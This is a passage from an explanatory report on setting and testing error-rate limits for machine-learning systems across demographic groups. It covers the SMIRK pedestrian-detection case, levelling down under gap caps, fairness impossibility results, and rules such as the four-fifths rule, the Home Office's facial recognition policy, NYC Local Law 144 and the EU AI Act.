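The fifth step is the most doubtful. Consecutive images of a sign are almost identical, so a network that misses a faded sign once will probably miss it again. In the worst case, the misses would always come in complete runs of twelve. The network would still miss 10% of images, but the system would overlook 10% of signs, 500 times the allowance. Pai accepts that the images aren't independent, but argues that assuming independence is fine for setting the requirement as long as nobody relies on it in testing. This seems right only if the testers also count overlooked signs over whole approaches, because a test on separate images could pass the network without revealing runs of misses.

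Pai treats all signs together, but the same formula can be applied to a single group. If the network missed 20% of images at night, the system would overlook about 0.39% of signs at night. That is almost 20 times the allowance and almost 80 times the share overlooked at a miss rate of 10%.

The method also works for systems that include people. If the bank wants to refuse at most 0.5% of honest payments, and its staff check every flag and clear nine out of ten wrong ones, the model may flag up to 5% of them. But staff who see the model's score may agree with it without checking carefully. If they clear a smaller share of the wrong flags on new accounts, that group needs a tighter limit on the model.

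The method needs an agreed tolerable rate and a sound account of how errors combine. Aviation has these, but lenders deciding whom to refuse a loan usually have neither.

### Asking what current models can achieve

SMIRK's numbers do not follow from any accident rate, even though it has a full safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. The team took the 93% from a worked example in a guide to assuring machine-learning components, then checked that its own model could reach it. An earlier paper inspired the 7% and the 0.1%. SMIRK took most of its requirements from a pedestrian-detection study, which Pai similarly criticises for explaining little about how its numbers follow from safety objectives.

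There is a case for considering what current models can achieve when setting a limit. People tend to ignore a limit that no model can meet, or the limit keeps a useful system out of service. Comparing a model with the best available ones also shows whether its supplier has made a serious effort. However, a limit set this way reflects what the technology can do rather than how much error people can tolerate. If every face-recognition model performed badly on dark skin, an "achievable" limit would permit that poor performance.

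SMIRK's testers reported results for eight groups as well as for the whole test set, but the team set no limits for the groups. This table gives the share of images, at all distances, in which the system missed the pedestrian. The "safety cage" is a second network that rejects images unlike the training data, to prevent braking when no pedestrian is there.

| Pedestrians | Missed without the safety cage | Missed with the safety cage |
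|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Men | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Women | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Children | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| People partly out of frame | 16.0% | 21.9% |

Within 80 metres, the safety cage cut false positives from 330 to 23 in about 158,000 images. Without it, the system would have broken its 0.1% limit. But the safety cage also raised missed images of men from 54 to 2,600. The published counts imply that nearly all of these misses were within 50 metres of the car, where the system missed roughly 9% of the images of men. The only man in these test images was a construction worker, so his clothes may have triggered the safety cage.

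A miss rate of 9% is above the 7% limit, and so is the 21.9% rate for people partly out of frame. The system still passed because the team applied the limit to all pedestrians within 50 metres together, and the miss rate for that group was 3.2%. The requirements state that the system must identify pedestrians "irrespective of" differences in pose, size and appearance, but they set no number for this. Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements, and the team checked children separately against the limits. The team also recorded the problem with people partly out of frame in a log of known errors.

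Even when a requirement states a number, the evaluation may apply a different one. Another SMIRK requirement sets a 1% limit on sequences in which the system misses a pedestrian in two or more of five consecutive images. The results table applies a 3% limit instead, and the system scored 2.3%, which is within that limit but above the required 1%.

It is better to set the limit on other grounds and then check it against what models can achieve. Suppose the bank's harm budget gives a limit of 0.5% for wrongful refusals, its existing process has a rate of 1.2%, and the best model it can find has a rate of 0.8%. The limit should stay at 0.5%. The bank could still use the model if it texted customers to confirm a flagged payment before refusing it. It could also restrict the model to cases it handles well, as the SMIRK team did by designing only for clear daylight on rural roads with at most one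 pedestrian.

### Absolute caps, gap caps and levelling down

An absolute cap can allow a large gap between groups. If SMIRK had missed 6.9% of nearby men, it would have met a 7% cap for men, even though it missed only about 0.3% of nearby women. A cap on the difference between the two rates would have caught this, and someone might then have asked about the construction worker's clothes.

But an organisation can meet a gap cap by making the better-served group worse off, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call levelling down. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among White patients. Suppose the miss rates are 20% and 10%, and the gap cap is five percentage points. The developers first change some doubtful "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which lowers their miss rate to 17% but causes some unnecessary scans.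 Going further would cause too many false alarms, so the developers change some doubtful "high risk" predictions for White patients to "low risk", which raises the miss rate for White patients to 12%. The model now meets the cap, but the second change makes it miss 20 more of every 1,000 White patients with cancer and doesn't help any Black patients.

A limit on the gap between groups can make the better-off group worse off without anyone intending it. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the limit, and accuracy falls least when they change the predictions the model is least sure of. Both groups contain such cases, so moving both groups towards the middle loses less accuracy than bringing the worse-off group all the way up. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both.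 They also cite a study of computer vision in which most methods narrowed the gap by detecting fewer true cases, on average, in every group. People who report only the gap will not notice, because it shrinks whether the worse-off group improves or the better-off group gets worse.

They propose a "minimum rate constraint", which amounts to an absolute cap for each group. They tried it on census data by requiring a minimum rate of positive decisions for each group. As they raised the minimum, the rate for the worse-off group rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. But accuracy was typically lower than under a cap on the gap between groups that left the same gap.

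Levelling down can be justified. With ten interview places, one group can gain places only if another loses them, and removing an unearned advantage may be the purpose of the rule. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down for scarce goods such as funding for college sports, but not for cancer screening, because finding one patient's cancer takes nothing away from another patient.

The argument for using both caps is that an absolute cap protects people from harm, while a gap cap draws attention to a fault that may be easy to fix. If every group's error rate is capped at 2%, no two groups can differ by more than two points, so a gap cap has to be stricter than that to add anything. Measuring the gap as a ratio is often more useful at low error rates. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses a ratio, as does the four-fifths rule in American employment law, which a later section covers. But ratios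 can exaggerate tiny differences, so a ratio cap should apply only when the worse-off group's error rate is above some minimum.

There are serious objections to limiting both each group's error rate and the gap between groups. The gap is harder to measure than a single rate because chance affects both groups' samples. The best possible model may also exceed the gap limit if one group's cases are harder, as the first section explained. Each extra limit also rules out some models, perhaps including the one that is best for the worst-off group.

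These objections are much weaker if breaking the gap cap has milder consequences. The bank could refuse to release any model that exceeds an absolute cap. If a model broke only the gap cap, the bank could release it but require the team to find the cause within 60 days. The requirement should also bar the team from closing the gap by raising any group's error rate. To show that it had complied, the team would report each group's rates before and after the change.

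### Why some limits cannot hold together

People often want a flag to mean the same thing for every group. Positive predictive value (PPV) measures this as the share of flagged cases that are truly positive.

A model usually cannot meet a requirement that two groups have the same PPV, false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR) if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of truly positive cases. The table shows two groups that both have a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20%.

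| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly positive | 500 | 200 |
| Positives the model caught (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| All flagged cases (80% of them truly positive) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 800 |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 5% |

The same steps work for any numbers. Let *p* be the base rate. The model catches a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of all cases. These make up a share PPV of everything it flags, so the wrong flags come to *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the share of truly negative cases, 1 − *p*, gives the formula that Chouldechova published:

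*FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)*

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only the first factor can differ, and it rises with *p*, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. A model that catches any positives can avoid this difference only if the base rates are equal or it never flags a negative case. In the second case, the PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

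Chouldechova used the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, the American reoffending score. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be labelled high-risk. The company behind the score replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and FNR for both groups, the false positive rate would have had to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

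Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their first condition, calibration, requires that a score of 30% mean a 30% chance in each group. The other two require that the groups have the same average score among truly positive people and the same average score among truly negative people. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to human judges.

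### What the result leaves open

The result concerns equal rates, so it doesn't rule out fixed limits for each group. Suppose both groups in the table must have a PPV of at least 80%, an FNR of at most 20% and an FPR of at most 10%. The model in the table fails for Group A. A better model with a PPV of 90% and the same FNR would have FPRs of 8.9% and 2.2%, and would meet every limit.

An organisation can also require only some of the equalities. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that groups with different base rates can have equal miss rates and equal PPV, as long as their false positive rates may differ. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on how much harm a false positive does.

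Allowing small gaps between groups can make it possible to meet limits on all three measures at once. Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that practitioners rarely need exact equality and may be satisfied with a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. In experiments on five real datasets, they found many models that met all three limits despite moderate differences in base rates. Under the formula, if two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and both have a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20%, their false positive rates are 20% and 13.3%. If the first group instead has a PPV of 82% and an FNR of 22%, and the second has a PPV of 78% and an FNR of 18%, the false positive rates become 17.1% and 15.4%, and no gap is larger than four points.

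The same adjustment does little when the base rates are 50% and 20%, and the false positive rates still differ by 11 points. A better model helps more. With a PPV of 95% and an FNR of 20% in both groups, the false positive rates are 4.2% and 1.1%. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a model's outputs to come as close as possible to meeting several incompatible criteria at once, with little reported loss of performance.

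Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that approximate equality is possible only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This doesn't contradict Bell and colleagues, because how near these must be depends on how large a gap is allowed. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that, for a calibrated score, the suitably weighted gaps in average score between the groups must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the average distance between score and outcome. Base rates in the COMPAS data differ by 12 points, so with an average distance of 0.4, the weighted gaps would have to be at least 4.8 points. Limiting them to one point would require a much better score or different base rates.

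Base rates can change when people adjust their behaviour in response to the decision rule, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal PPV can then both hold. The impossibility result also concerns yes-or-no outcomes. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) constructs a case in which an imperfect model that predicts a quantity satisfies both calibration and balance, even though the groups' averages differ.

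Other replies question whether the equalities are desirable. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) objects to treating fairness as a purely mathematical property of the algorithm, because the real-world effects can be quite different. In the bank's case, confirming payments by text message would reduce the harm of a false positive for everyone, whatever the ratio between the groups.

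Anyone who sets several limits should put each group's base rate into the formula before agreeing to the limits. In the bank's data, 10% of payments from new accounts are fraudulent, compared with about 1% for other accounts. Suppose the bank caps the false positive rate at 2% for both groups and also requires a PPV of at least 80%. If the model misses 30% of frauds, the PPV requirement allows a false positive rate of 1.9% for new accounts, which is close to the cap. For other accounts it allows only 0.18%, so the 2% cap has no effect there.

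A PPV requirement can also fail without any change in the model. If fraud fell to 5% of payments from new accounts while both error rates stayed the same, the PPV would drop from 80% to about 65%. Limits on the false positive and false negative rates do not have this problem, so it is usually better to limit those rates and report the PPV.

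## Limits and reporting duties set by laws and regulators

An organisation that sets its own group limits also has to find out whether a law already sets some for it. Usually none does. None of the five rules in this table fixes a maximum error rate for each named group. (The US Food and Drug Administration's criteria for pulse oximeters, covered in the next section, come closer.)

| Rule | What it demands | Groups | Measure | Who checks, and how often | Status in December 2026 |
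|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule (US) | A number: a ratio of at least 80% | Race, sex and ethnic group | Selection rate | The employer, yearly; agencies and courts in a dispute | In force, but under threat |
| Immigration Enforcement policy (UK) | A number: at most 0.1% | None | False alerts among everyone scanned | The senior official in charge; no fixed interval | In force as internal policy |
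| Local Law 144 (New York City) | A published report by group | Race or ethnicity, sex, and their combinations | Ratio of selection rates | An independent auditor, yearly; a city agency enforces | In force |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | A method for reporting by group | The tester chooses | Biometric error rates | Whoever asks for the test | Voluntary standard |
| EU AI Act | A general duty, plus some figures by group | Those the system is meant for | The supplier chooses | Mostly the supplier, before sale and during use | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 |

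### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four American federal agencies adopted in 1978. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer hires, promotes or passes to the next stage. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 30% of male applicants would have to hire at least 24% of female applicants to meet the threshold.

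The agencies described the rule as a rule of thumb for spotting serious discrepancies. A smaller gap can still count against an employer if it is statistically significant, and the agencies may disregard a larger gap based on very few people. If a firm hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the women's hiring rate is 60% of the men's, but hiring one more woman would bring it to 80%.

Failing the rule isn't unlawful in itself. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the statute behind the guidelines, contains no such number. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) sets out the legal test. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, which means it falls more heavily on one group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with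 business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The same opinion, dated 9 June 2026, acknowledges that the guidelines are still in effect but concludes that they are unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to withdraw its part of them. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projects a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Even on that schedule, the guidelines would still be in force in December, and other agencies could continue using them afterwards. The federal personnel office has already removed references to them from its hiring regulations, though the law firm NT Lakis expects little practical effect on private employers.

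Employers would be unwise to stop measuring. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. The EEOC has also taken down its guidance on adverse impact in AI hiring tools, but the National Law Review notes that Title VII still applies to those tools. A Justice Department opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts.

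### Passing on selection rates and failing on errors

The four-fifths rule limits gaps in selection rates between groups, but it doesn't limit errors. In a hypothetical example, two firms each use a model to choose from 100 applicants in each of two groups, and it is known which applicants could do the job.

| | Firm 1, Group A | Firm 1, Group B | Firm 2, Group A | Firm 2, Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
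| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 50 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Able and selected | 40 | 20 | 54 | 27 |
| Unable but selected | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Selection rate** | 40% | 40% | 54% | 27% |
| **False negative rate** | 20% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| **False positive rate** | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Firm 1 has a selection-rate ratio of 100%, yet its model rejects 60% of the able applicants in Group B and fills their places almost at random. A 25% cap on false negatives would rule out this model. Firm 2 would easily meet that cap, but its ratio is 50%, so it fails the four-fifths rule. Firm 2 may still be at fault, since it might have advertised in places where few able people from Group B would see the job, which error rates don't measure.

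The ratio also hides differences in refusal rates when nearly everyone is approved. If a model approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 92%, well above the 80% threshold, but the second group's applicants are five times as likely to be refused. A four-fifths rule on approvals would therefore give people very little protection from a model like the bank's fraud check, where refusals are rare but cause the harm.

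Selection rates have the practical advantage that anyone can count them. An employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can't count its false negatives without a special study. A regulator that wants a figure from every employer every year will therefore tend to prefer selection rates.

### A number for everyone together

The UK's Home Office sets an error limit for the live facial recognition its Immigration Enforcement teams use. Cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert staff to a possible match. According to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), the Home Office published version 2.3 of its policy on 8 October 2026, and the policy also covers administrative immigration enforcement. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) lists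 accuracy thresholds among the rules.

Under the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, from February, the false alert rate should be 0.1% or less. This rate is the number of people who wrongly trigger an alert divided by the number who pass the camera. The limit applies to everyone together, and the policy sets no separate limit for any group. It also sets no minimum for the true recognition rate, the share of watchlisted people whom the system spots. The October version may have changed these figures. Biometric Update noted that the false alert rate, at 0.1%, was already the only metric with a stated target in the policy's first version.

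A group's false alert rate can therefore be much higher than the limit. If one passenger in ten belongs to a group with a false alert rate of 0.9%, and the rate for everyone else is 0.01%, the overall rate is 0.099% and the system meets the limit.

The policy does provide for some monitoring. When the system gives a false alert, officials will try to keep anonymised demographic data about it, so they can look for bias. These records might show that six of ten false alerts concerned Black passengers, but they would not include the number of Black passengers who walked past without an alert, which is needed to calculate the group's false alert rate. The police force that lends the equipment is also responsible for bias testing "when necessary", which does not commit it to a particular date.

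The Home Office relies mainly on a study by the National Physical Laboratory, which placed volunteers in crowds during five police deployments in 2022. With 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the false alert rate was 0.017% at a decision threshold of 0.60. There were no false alerts at 0.64, the setting that Immigration Enforcement uses. The 0.1% limit is therefore loose, because the false alert rate at 0.60 could rise almost sixfold without exceeding it.

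The same study found no statistically significant difference in recognition by race or gender at 0.60, and the policy concludes from this that "the systems performance is not biased towards any race or gender". That doesn't follow, because a study can miss a real difference between groups, and the policy describes the number of people with a false alert as very small.

Actual deployments add little evidence. The government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* reports that a camera at the port of Holyhead scanned 2,038 faces over three days and produced no alerts. The upper confidence bound on the false alert rate, at the 5% level, is therefore about 0.15%, so this result alone can't show that the system meets even the overall limit of 0.1%. That would take about 3,000 faces without a false alert. For a group that made up a tenth of the passengers, the bound would be about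 1.5%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 30,000 passengers in total.

The false alert rate also depends on the size of the watchlist. In the laboratory's study, the rate fell from 0.017% to 0.002% when the watchlist shrank from 10,000 faces to 1,000. If wider powers lead to longer watchlists, false alerts will probably become more common even if the software does not change.

Some wrongful stops would never appear in the false alert rate. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, warns that errors in the Home Office's databases could lead to people being wrongly flagged, as The Dispute Index reports. Someone whom officials had listed by mistake would count as a correct alert, because the policy defines a false alert by whether the person is on the watchlist. The policy forbids enforcement action based on an alert alone, so a member of staff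 might still catch the mistake. (A planned statute on police use of such technology, covered in a later section, would create an independent watchdog.)

### Figures by group without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as under the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 30% can keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a Title VII claim.

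The city requires figures for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, which would reveal a model that fails only Black men and White women. But the auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

For tools that give a score, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can miss differences at the employer's cutoff. If a firm interviews only the top 10%, two groups could have equal shares above the median while one has hardly anyone in the top 10%.

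Enforcement has been weak. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. It could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool's output carries a great deal of weight in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves, so an employer with no report may have ignored the law or decided that it didn't apply.

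New York State's comptroller audited the city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in 2025. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The agency mostly waited for complaints, which is a poor method because rejected candidates seldom know that software played a part. The fine for a first violation is at most $500.

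Local Law 144 takes its race and ethnicity categories from a federal form, the EEO-1. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their workforce by race and sex in ten broad job categories. In July 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending these reports (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcing the law and may even encourage discrimination. It took comments on the proposal until 24 August (EEOC, 2026). The reports describe who works at a company but contain no selection or error rates, so they cannot show that a model is failing a group, though they could give an investigator a reason to look.

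ISO/IEC 19795-10, the 2024 standard on demographic differences mentioned in the first section, describes how testers of fingerprint, face and other biometric systems should assign people to groups, estimate each group's error rates and report the variation between them. It doesn't set a limit on that variation. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but a buyer who writes a group limit into a contract can cite the standard for the test method and add the number.

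### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the broadest scope of these rules and the vaguest wording. Its strictest duties fall on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, which include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Four of the Act's provisions are relevant to errors in groups.

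- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The supplier must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use.
- Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific persons or groups it is meant for.
- Annex IV requires the technical file to include degrees of accuracy for those persons or groups, alongside the overall expected accuracy.
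- Article 10 requires the supplier to examine its data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The Act therefore comes close to requiring an error report by group, but it doesn't specify the groups or the metric. A supplier could report overall accuracy for men and women but leave out false negatives, or results for older women. The instructions go to the organisation that buys the system, and the technical file goes to the authorities if they ask for it, so a person whom the system rejects sees neither.

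Most suppliers check their own compliance before they sell the system, but some biometric systems need an outside assessor. Suppliers must also collect data on how the system performs in use. National authorities can investigate and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the higher of the two limits applies.

None of these four duties applies yet. They were due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for these systems. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. Under a grace period, systems already on the market by the applicable date generally fall under the duties only if their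 design changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid them for years.

The Omnibus also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This helps suppliers measure errors by group, because they can't calculate a false negative rate for an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity.

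Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard, a supplier that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. CEN and CENELEC have been drafting documents on accuracy and on managing bias, but they were late, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the duties. Even a finished standard may only give suppliers a method for choosing and justifying their own level of accuracy.

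### The case against fixed numbers, and the case for them

European lawmakers had good reason to write "appropriate" instead of setting an error rate, because the Act covers tools that sort job applications, mark exams and assess visa claims, and no single rate could suit all of them. The Act requires suppliers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A number in a statute is also hard to change, and a limit can end up far looser than what the technology achieves, as the Home Office's 0.1% did.

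The U.S. Office of Legal Counsel objects for a different reason. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal outcomes will make decisions by race to make those outcomes more equal. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was unlawful discrimination. The Office adds that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so almost any employer could face a claim.

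Former leaders of the EEOC and other equal-opportunity officials reject this reasoning. According to Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in the New Haven case that no other justice joined.

Whoever is right about the law, the worry about quotas is much stronger for limits on selection rates than for limits on errors. Firm 1 equalized its selection rates by picking 20 people from Group B who couldn't do the job, which would have broken a cap on errors. An employer can meet an error cap by judging applicants more accurately, without a target for how many it selects from each group. Some legal difficulties remain, because the opinion also treats neutral changes as discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial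 balance. Using a different decision threshold for each group raises further problems, which a later section covers.

Critics of open-ended duties say they leave the hardest choices to the company that gains most from a lenient answer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether accuracy has to be sufficient in every relevant subgroup. Unless the law settles this, a supplier can answer in its own favour. Buyers can't compare two products if each supplier picks its own metric. Inspectors also have trouble, because it is far easier to show that an error rate exceeds 2% than that it is inappropriate.

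New York's experience suggests that requiring employers to publish reports is a weak substitute for a numerical limit when few of them publish and nobody follows up. A limit alone wouldn't have fixed this, because the city's agency was barely checking whether the reports existed.

A regulator could require each supplier to state its own error limits instead of choosing one number for every use. The supplier would name the groups, give a maximum false positive and false negative rate for each, explain how it chose those rates, and face penalties if the system exceeded them. The AI Act partly does this by requiring suppliers to declare their accuracy. Buyers can already ask for error rates by group and write them into contracts as limits, without waiting until December 2027.

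## Writing the limit as a sentence that can be tested

A requirement that a bank's fraud model "work well for older customers" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify who counts as older, which mistakes matter or how many are too many. A requirement is specific enough to test when two testers working independently would reach the same verdict from the same data.

### From a wish to a requirement

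The bank has to settle nine things before a tester can start.

| Part | The bank's choice |
|---|---|
| Rule for membership | The cardholder is 70 or over on the day of the payment |
| Population and period | Card payments from personal accounts, July to September 2026 |
| Error and denominator | Honest payments that the model flags, divided by all the group's honest payments |
| Limit | 4% |
| Evidence rule | The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound must be at most 4% |
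| Data source | The payment log, matched with fraud reports 60 days after each payment |
| Minimum sample | 400 honest payments |
| Owner | The head of customer protection |
| Consequence | No release until the model meets the limit |

The 4% limit comes from a harm budget of one wrongful refusal per customer every two years. Each of these customers makes about 125 card payments a year, so the budget allows wrongful refusals on 0.4% of payments. Staff clear nine out of ten wrong flags, so the model may wrongly flag ten times as many payments, or 4%.

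In prose, the requirement might look like this.

> The model shall flag at most 4% of honest card payments made from personal accounts by cardholders aged 70 or over on the day of the payment. A payment is honest if nobody reports it as fraud within 60 days. If the existing system refused a payment, staff ask the customer whether it was honest. The test team draws at least 400 honest payments at random from the log for July to September 2026, and fixes the sample size before running the model. The model meets the limit if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is at most 4%, and breaches it if the one-sided 95% lower bound is above 4%. Any other result counts as "not shown". The bank rejects a model that breaches the limit. If the result is "not shown", the bank may run the model without acting on its flags, and test it once more on new payments. The head of customer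 protection signs the result.

The same requirement can go into a short file that software can read.

```yaml
id: fraud-fpr-age-70
version: 1.0
group: cardholder_age_on_payment_date >= 70
missing_age: report_separately
population: card payments, personal accounts
period: 2026-07-01 to 2026-09-30
error: flagged_honest_payments / honest_payments
limit: 0.04
evidence_rule:
  method: exact binomial
  met: upper_bound_95_one_sided <= 0.04
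  breach: lower_bound_95_one_sided > 0.04
  otherwise: not_shown
data_source: payment log + fraud reports after 60 days
refused_payments: staff confirm with customer
sampling: random, size fixed in advance
minimum_sample: 400 honest payments
owner: head of customer protection
if_breach: reject model
if_not_shown: run without acting on flags, one retest
```

The bank's release software can read this entry and block any model that has no "met" result. A person still has to check the lines written in words, such as how staff confirm refused payments. The bank should keep both versions under the same version number, or people will eventually argue about which one counts.

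Several of these details keep the test from making the model look better than it is. If the team left out the payments that the existing system had refused, it would be testing on the least suspicious ones. If it took every payment from 20 customers instead of sampling payments at random, one customer with unusual habits could account for most of the errors, or the sample could miss such customers. If it checked the result after every payment and stopped at the first pass, too many bad models would pass. Retests are limited for a similar reason, since a model just over the error limit has about a 5% chance of passing one test by luck and nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

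The minimum sample counts honest payments, not all payments, because they are the denominator of the false positive rate.

### Who has to prove what

The evidence rule is the most important part because it decides who loses when the data are unclear. Suppose the team tests 400 honest payments and the model flags 12 of them. Here is how to read that result under three common rules.

| The model passes if | Result with 12 errors in 400 | Most errors it could make in 400 and still pass |
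|---|---|---|
| The measured rate is at most 4% | 3.0%, pass | 16 |
| The upper confidence bound is at most 4% | About 4.8%, fail | 9 |
| The measured rate is not significantly above 4% | Pass | 23 |

Here, a rate is "significantly above 4%" if a model with a true rate of exactly 4% would make at least that many errors in under 5% of samples. The threshold is 24 errors, so a model could wrongly flag 23 of the honest payments in the test, or 5.75%, and still pass. A supplier and a buyer who had agreed on "at most 4%" but not on the evidence rule could therefore disagree about any result from 10 to 23 errors, even though both were using defensible methods.

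Comparing the measured error rate with the limit assigns no burden of proof. A model whose true error rate is just over the limit passes about half the time, and a larger sample doesn't change that.

The upper-bound rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model. A model whose true error rate is above 4% will pass at most 5% of tests, but many models that meet the limit will fail too. With 400 cases, a model with a true rate of 3% passes only 24% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% passes 72% of the time. A supplier can improve those odds by building a better model or testing more cases, and the bank should want both. The next section covers how many cases a test needs.

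The "not significantly above" rule puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is unsafe. A model over the limit, such as one with a true error rate of 8% when the limit is 4%, is also more likely to pass if the sample is small.

| Honest payments tested | Chance that the model passes as "not significantly above 4%" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 96% |
| 50 | 63% |
| 400 | 5% |

A supplier who tested nobody would have no significant evidence of a problem. But under the upper-bound rule, a supplier who tests fewer than 74 cases can't pass, even with a perfect score, because so few cases can't rule out an error rate above 4%.

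Some proposals for monitoring AI put the burden of proof on whoever alleges a failure. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a test for whether a medical model has got worse since its release. The user chooses the largest acceptable drop in performance, and the test assumes that the actual drop is no larger unless the data strongly contradict this.

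That can make sense for an alarm. A hospital that watches many groups would otherwise get constant warnings about small ones, and the model has presumably passed a stricter test already. But Dolin and colleagues point out that the right answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. A hospital with few confirmed diagnoses for a group would then rarely get an alarm, however badly the model performed, so the absence of an alarm shouldn't count as proof that the model still meets its limit.

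The case for putting the burden on the supplier before release is that the supplier decides how many cases to test and profits from the sale, while the customers who would suffer from the errors can't run their own test. The strongest objection is that if a small group has only 60 suitable cases, no model can pass, and everyone may be left with an older process that treats the group worse. The bank might also be tempted to drop the group from its list to get the model released.

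The "not shown" result can handle this. With 12 errors in 400, the lower bound is about 1.7%, so the test has not shown a breach either. The bank can run the model without acting on its flags until it has more data, which causes a delay but harms no customers. If the existing process is clearly worse for the group, a limited release with extra staff checks may be better. For errors that do serious harm, though, the model should probably stay out of use until someone has shown that it meets the limit.

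### Proving that two groups are close enough

Gap caps have the same problem. A supplier may report "no statistically significant difference between older and younger customers" as if this showed that the model treats them alike. The Home Office drew this kind of conclusion about its facial recognition, as the previous section described.

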